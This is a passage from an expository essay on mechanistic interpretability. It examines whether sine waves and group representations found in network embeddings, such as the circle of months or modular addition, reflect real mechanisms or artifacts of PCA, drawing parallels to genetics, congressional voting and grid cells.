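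They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value. This lowered the loss, which they argue the matrix algorithm doesn't predict. This evidence seems less decisive, because He and colleagues' network for modular addition, which computes with waves, also kept perfect accuracy after the same replacement.

The output weights distinguish the accounts better. Neurons that tested for the same coset had output weights with an average correlation of 81 per cent. For neurons that used different but equivalent subgroups, the correlation was about zero, even though they often shared an irreducible representation. If the representation were the network's basic unit, we would expect these neurons' output weights to be more strongly correlated.

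Both research teams nevertheless found the same irreducible representations in the weights. A pattern that depends only on where a permutation moves object 1 is a constant plus entries from the standard representation, so a network that sorts permutations by position will appear to have learned that representation. Stander and colleagues prove that the network's scores will also correlate with the traces in Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. Finding a group's irreducible representations in a network therefore doesn't establish that the network multiplies their matrices.

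The order in which networks learn the representations depends partly on how they receive their inputs. In these experiments, each operation is an arbitrary symbol. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) instead encode each operation as a vector in which some representations can be stronger than others. They prove that two-layer networks with very small starting weights learn one irreducible representation at a time, in an order set by these strengths. The networks must combine a sequence of operations, and a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. Deeper networks avoid this by combining neighbouring operations in pairs, so the number of layers they need is proportional to the logarithm of the length.

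### Networks that ignore a transformation

A network's output can also stay the same when its input is transformed. An image classifier, for example, should give the same answer if someone rotates the picture. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, if a finite group of transformations leaves a network's output unchanged, the network's weights contain the group's irreducible representations.

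The proof is short for a single neuron that computes |w·x|², where w is a list of complex weights and x is a signal on a ring. Shifting the input one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way. If shifting the input never changes the output, the shifted weights therefore compute the same function as the original ones. This is possible only if they differ by a complex factor of size 1. So every shift multiplies w by a constant, and only Fourier modes have this property.

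For other groups, the factor becomes a matrix and the weights contain an irreducible representation. If the weights are also orthonormal, they contain every irreducible representation of the group and form its complete Fourier transform. One can then recover an unknown group from the network, because multiplying the weights for two elements g and h gives the weights for their product gh. Marchetti and colleagues did this for three small groups, including the six symmetries of a triangle. However, their training directly rewarded invariance and orthonormal weights, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but doesn't show that ordinary training meets its conditions.

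The theorem requires complex weights, while ordinary networks use real ones. In deep networks, it covers only the first layer, and Marchetti and colleagues don't know whether it extends to attention. It also doesn't cover waves confined to a small region, such as the striped edge detectors that image networks often learn.

### Three places for a symmetry

These results all lead to irreducible representations, but they start from different assumptions.

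| Source of the symmetry | What stays the same | What determines which representations appear |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus (months, chords) | The co-occurrence table, when all the words move together | The kernel |
| The task (modular addition, permutations) | The rule relating the inputs to the right answer | The starting weights and the encoding of the inputs |
| The network's output (a classifier that ignores rotation) | The output, when the input moves | All of them appear if the weights are orthonormal |

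The invariance theorem can't explain the circle of months, because a language model has to respond differently to "March" and "April". The theory of word embeddings requires only that the statistics stay the same when every month shifts by the same amount, and each month still gets a different vector. The output of a network that combines permutations also has to change when one input changes, so it isn't invariant either.

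## Are the sine waves in the network, or only one way to describe it?

Researchers found most of the waves in language models by running principal component analysis on the models' vectors. This method can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates, so the waves could come from the analysis and not the network. They could also depend on the choice of coordinates. We can rotate the months' vectors so that their coordinates no longer look like waves, without changing how the points are arranged relative to each other.

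### Waves from data that don't oscillate

In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) builds a list of 250 numbers by repeating each of 50 random values five times in a row, then makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with wrap-around. The principal components of these copies are sines and cosines, although the original list has no repeating pattern. Every shift is equally likely, so the covariance between two places in the list depends only on how far apart they are, and the earlier argument about shifts on a ring applies. The random values affect only the strength of each wave.

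Shinn (2023) called such components "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that these oscillations appear when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when the same short signal occurs at slightly different times.

*Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014) works through the case of different times. Suppose every neuron in a recording responds with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), but some respond slightly earlier than others. For a small time difference τ, the response is roughly

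z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ z′(t).

If all the neurons pulsed at the same time, a single component would describe them. When their timing differs, a second component appears that resembles the pulse's slope, z′, which has one peak and one trough. A third resembles the slope of z′ and has one more turning point. These components look like waves of increasing frequency, even though each neuron produced only one pulse. If the pulse has a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds and the time differences have one of 50 milliseconds, the second component has about 3 per cent of the first one's variance.

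### Genes and votes

Geneticists argued for years about a similar effect. Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped the principal components of human genetic variation across Europe and interpreted the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. As *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts, Novembre and Stephens showed in 2008 that similar gradients can arise without any expansion if people who live close together are genetically more alike. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) adds that this local similarity creates periodic shapes on the maps, which make the effects of real migrations hard to recognise. The gradients can mislead even when an expansion did happen. When François and colleagues simulated the spread of Neolithic farmers, the gradients often ran at right angles to the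 direction of travel.

The closest parallel to the years of history is voting in the 2005 US House of Representatives. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) took the 401 members who had taken part in at least 90 per cent of 669 votes, measured how often each pair disagreed, and reduced the table to three dimensions. The members lay along two horseshoes, one for each party.

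Diaconis and colleagues explain a single horseshoe by imagining politicians evenly spaced on a line from left to right. Each bill splits the line at a random point, and everyone on one side votes yes while everyone on the other votes no. The votes on each bill therefore switch once along the line and never oscillate. Two politicians disagree on a bill only if the split falls between them, so the share of bills on which they disagree equals their distance d. Because large distances are less reliable in practice, Diaconis and colleagues replace d with 1 − e^(−d), which is equivalent to using an exponential kernel.

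This is the kernel that Karkada and colleagues fitted to the years. If we set σ = 2 in their equations for an open line and rescale the line to length 1, we get the same equations that Diaconis and colleagues derived for politicians 18 years earlier. The first wave completes 0.58 of a cycle along the line and the second completes 1.02.

The order of the politicians along the curves did contain information. It mostly agreed with the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a campaign group, gives for voting the liberal way on 20 selected bills. As an exception, two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, both scored 15 per cent but were far apart in the order, in places 248 and 373. They never took the liberal position on the same bill. The curve orders politicians by how similarly they vote, which closely but not perfectly matches their ideology.

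The horseshoe is much less informative. De Leeuw later pointed out that, for this kind of table, the first component rises steadily along the line and the second rises and then falls. Plotting any two such patterns against each other gives a horseshoe, whether or not they are sine waves.

### Smoothness or a real cycle?

These examples support the symmetry account because they follow from the same mathematics. If similarity depends only on distance, we should expect waves whether the items are words, politicians or places. Park (2024) derives the waves for physical systems on a regular grid in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) discusses them for small patches of photographs, but notes that the components are exact sinusoids only in a mathematical limit.

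But the same mathematics limits what we can infer from a plot. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical signs of phantom oscillations: each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more of the variance. Karkada and colleagues predict the same signs for years. A language model can produce them just by giving nearby years similar vectors, so they are not evidence of cycles in history or of a special mechanism for making waves.

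One way to detect a real cycle is to change the range of years and see whether the wavelength stays the same. If the kernel falls to 1/e over 80 years, the formulas for an open line give the third component a wavelength of about 198 years for the range 1700 to 2020, but about 77 years for 1900 to 2020. Neither wavelength corresponds to a cycle in history. Gemma also represents years with the same last digit as similar, and that pattern repeats every ten years whatever range we choose.

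We can check the yearly cycle of the months directly in the Wikipedia table, without principal component analysis. If the months formed an open line, December and January would be the least similar pair, but they are about as closely related as other neighbouring months. The ring is therefore a property of the text. However, similarity that varies smoothly around a ring is enough to produce a rough circle in the plots, so the quantitative fits to the corpus are stronger evidence than the plots.

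Shuffling the labels is a weak comparison for the same reason. It destroys the smoothness as well as the symmetry, so almost any smooth arrangement would beat it. A stricter comparison would use artificial vectors that vary smoothly but whose kernel is wider in some parts of the scale than in others.

Kitouni and colleagues faced this problem with networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as their binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The embeddings of these numbers formed a helix, and the leading components of the proton embeddings also separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness can't explain this split, because alternating between even and odd is the fastest possible wave over whole numbers, and a smooth kernel makes the fastest wave the weakest. Physics gives a better explanation, since a standard formula for binding energy includes a pairing term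 that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are even or odd.

### Waves or bumps

Suppose we accept that the months' vectors have the predicted geometry. We can still describe that geometry in more than one way, because the Gram matrix fixes the vectors only up to a rotation or reflection. The four seasons from the earlier example, which score 1 with themselves, 0.5 with their neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season, have these two sets of coordinates:

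| Season | As waves | As bumps |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | 0.74, 0.63, 0, 0.22 | 0.93, 0.26, 0.04, 0.26 |
| Spring | 0.74, 0, 0.63, −0.22 | 0.26, 0.93, 0.26, 0.04 |
| Summer | 0.74, −0.63, 0, 0.22 | 0.04, 0.26, 0.93, 0.26 |
| Autumn | 0.74, 0, −0.63, −0.22 | 0.26, 0.04, 0.26, 0.93 |

In the wave version, the coordinates are the constant, the cosine, the sine and the alternating wave. In the bump version, each coordinate is largest for one season, smaller for its neighbours and almost zero for the opposite season. Both versions give the same inner products. For winter and spring, the bumps give 2 × 0.93 × 0.26 + 2 × 0.26 × 0.04 ≈ 0.5, as the waves do. A linear probe works equally well on both, and principal component analysis turns the bumps back into waves.

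The simplified word2vec model's loss depends only on inner products, so it is the same for both versions. Karkada and colleagues rotate the embeddings onto their principal components before comparing them with the theory. This is legitimate because the theory concerns the arrangement of the points, but it means that a single entry in the original embeddings need not follow a single wave. The mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested for maps is a description in terms of bumps rather than waves, and neither a Gram matrix nor a linear probe can rule it out.

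Compression limits the freedom to choose between waves and bumps. If an embedding keeps only the pair of waves with one cycle a year, every direction in that plane gives a wave of the same frequency and only the phase varies, so no rotation can produce a narrow bump. If the embedding also keeps the constant and the two waves with two cycles a year, it has five dimensions, enough for five bumps spaced 2.4 months apart. The more frequencies a model keeps, the more freely a researcher can choose to describe it with waves or bumps.

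An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the values before they reach it changes what the network computes. Individual neurons can therefore determine which coordinates to use when looking for the waves. In the small networks for modular addition, most neurons respond to a single frequency, so the waves appear in the network's own coordinates without any rotation by a researcher.

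### When the circle disappears

A network can also learn something other than a circle, even when the data have the right symmetry. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The inputs had twelve features whose correlations depended only on their distance around a ring. A linear autoencoder kept the leading principal components, so its features stayed on the ring-like structure at every size they tested below twelve dimensions for the compressed representation. With a ReLU at the output, the autoencoder learned the same circular structure below six dimensions. From six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs. At twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, with no circular arrangement.

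One dimension can store two features in opposite directions, one as 1 and the other as −1. When only the first feature is present, the hidden value is 1. The first feature's output is then 1, and its partner's would be −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0. The same works when only the partner is present. If both are present, they cancel and the method fails, so it suits features that rarely occur together.

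This arrangement still has the symmetry of the ring if the paired features are exact opposites on it, like January and July. Each feature then has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with its partner and 0 with all the others, so the inner product depends only on distance. The waves are still eigenvectors, with eigenvalue 2 for frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and 0 for the even frequencies. Three circles are therefore equally strong, and none stands out. None stands out at twelve dimensions either, because every frequency is equally strong. These solutions and the familiar circle are all consistent with the symmetry.

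The circle vanishes here but survives in full-size word embeddings because the training objectives differ. Word embeddings are trained to reproduce M\*, a table that contains the circle, so extra dimensions make the copy more accurate. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce each input separately. When it has few dimensions, correlations between features help because the presence of one feature is evidence for its neighbours. With enough dimensions, it can reproduce the inputs without using these correlations.

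Weight decay favours the compressed solution, which projects the features onto m principal components, because its squared weights add up to only m. An autoencoder that stores d features and filters out the interference with a ReLU needs d vectors of length about 1, so its squared weights add up to about d. With twelve features and four dimensions, the totals are 4 for the compressed solution and about 12 for the other.

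Prieto and colleagues also trained ReLU autoencoders on Wikipedia text, recording only which of 10,000 words appeared in each chunk. With 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle. In larger autoencoders, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals still kept their order. The size at which a structure disappears therefore depends on the words. Symmetric text doesn't guarantee a circle in real language models of every size, so we have to measure how strongly a given model compresses the months.

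The same study shows that a map can form without any correlations in the data, because the task requires it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to say in which direction one US city lies from another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no pair was more common than any other. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the directions in its representations that encode the coordinates left the network 93 per cent accurate, compared with 98 per cent normally, while removing them reduced accuracy to 22 per cent. To tell whether a shape comes from correlations in the data, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether it matches how often its items occur together. This test may not be decisive in a language model, since nearby cities co-occur in text and the model also has to answer questions about where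 they are.

### The same correlations, different features

Principal component analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of values, and very different data can have the same correlations. For example, each signal in one dataset could be a single bump at a random position on a ring, and each signal in another could be random noise on the ring, blurred with a bump of the same shape. Apart from the constant pattern and an overall scale, both datasets have the same covariance table, so they have the same principal components, which are waves.

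Waves are an awkward description of the first set, because each signal has a single bump, and building it from waves takes many frequencies whose peaks all line up at one place. A network that responds to more than pairwise correlations can detect this alignment and learn a local feature for each part of the ring. The blurred noise is Gaussian, so it has no structure beyond its pairwise correlations for such a network to find.

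Ingrosso and Goldt reported in 2022 that networks trained on shift-invariant images learned localised filters when the images were non-Gaussian. The images' statistics were the same at every position, as the symmetry argument requires, but the filters were not waves extending across the whole image.

This matters for language models because they learn from whole sentences as well as from pairs of words. A transformer might first learn mostly pairwise statistics, then develop a few local features if they described a scale better than waves did. The months could still form a circle in its principal components, since evenly spaced local features can also be arranged in a circle.

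### Grid cells

A similar question arises in neuroscience. An animal's place cells fire when it is in a particular spot, while its grid cells fire at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Karkada and colleagues note that this pattern can be built from a few Fourier modes, and they suggest that learning to predict an animal's next position would create such representations spontaneously.

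In *Extracting grid characteristics from spatially distributed place cell inputs using non-negative PCA*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2015) simulated an animal exploring a space and passed the activity of its place cells to a network with a single output. The network's weights converged to the leading principal component of the input. Both the network and ordinary principal component analysis produced periodic patterns, but these were closer to square grids than triangular ones.

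A square room naturally produces square grids. A wave from east to west and a wave from north to south have the same eigenvalue, and their sum has peaks on a square grid. A triangular grid requires three waves at 60° to one another. To get triangular grids like those in the brain, Dordek and colleagues required every weight to be non-negative.

The shape of the patterns suggests why this helps. The sum of two perpendicular waves of height 1 ranges from −2 to 2. The sum of three such waves at 60°, with their peaks aligned, ranges from −1.5 to 3. Its troughs are half as deep as its peaks are high, so it needs less correction than the two-wave sum to become non-negative.

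The symmetry of space therefore explains why waves appear, and the constraint on individual connections determines how they combine. A theory that predicts only the Gram matrix can't predict what a single grid cell does, because it doesn't determine the axes. It is also uncertain how far trained networks explain grid cells. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks trained to navigate rarely develop grid patterns unless researchers choose particular settings.

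### Looking for a wave code

A network has a wave code in the strong sense if its own parts treat the frequencies separately. Kitouni and colleagues kept only the leading principal components in their nuclear networks and recovered most of the accuracy, which shows that the discarded dimensions mattered little. This can't test for a wave code in the strong sense, because the waves and the bumps occupy the same leading dimensions and either code would give the same result.

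Changing the helix's shape is more informative. When Kitouni and colleagues stretched the helix along its axis, the predicted binding energies changed by a constant amount, and when they widened it, the curves in the predictions became sharper. These results connect the helix to the output, but a network that read positions with local features might also respond regularly.

The most direct test is to measure how much of each neuron's response to the twelve months belongs to its strongest frequency, for the neurons that read the vectors. A neuron that responds in a yearly wave is weak evidence for sine waves, because the slowest wave already dominates the months' vectors and even a neuron that reads a random direction will usually show it. Neurons tuned purely to two or three cycles a year would be much stronger evidence, while neurons that each respond to one part of the year would be evidence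 for bumps instead.

Another test is to switch off the neurons tuned to one frequency and check whether the model makes the mistakes we would expect if it lost that wave. For example, a model without the waves of two cycles a year should confuse neighbouring months more often. The experiments on Llama's 28 neurons are similar, but those neurons carry the base-10 waves for sums. For the circle of months, the interventions show that later layers can use a point's angle, which they could do with either waves or bumps.
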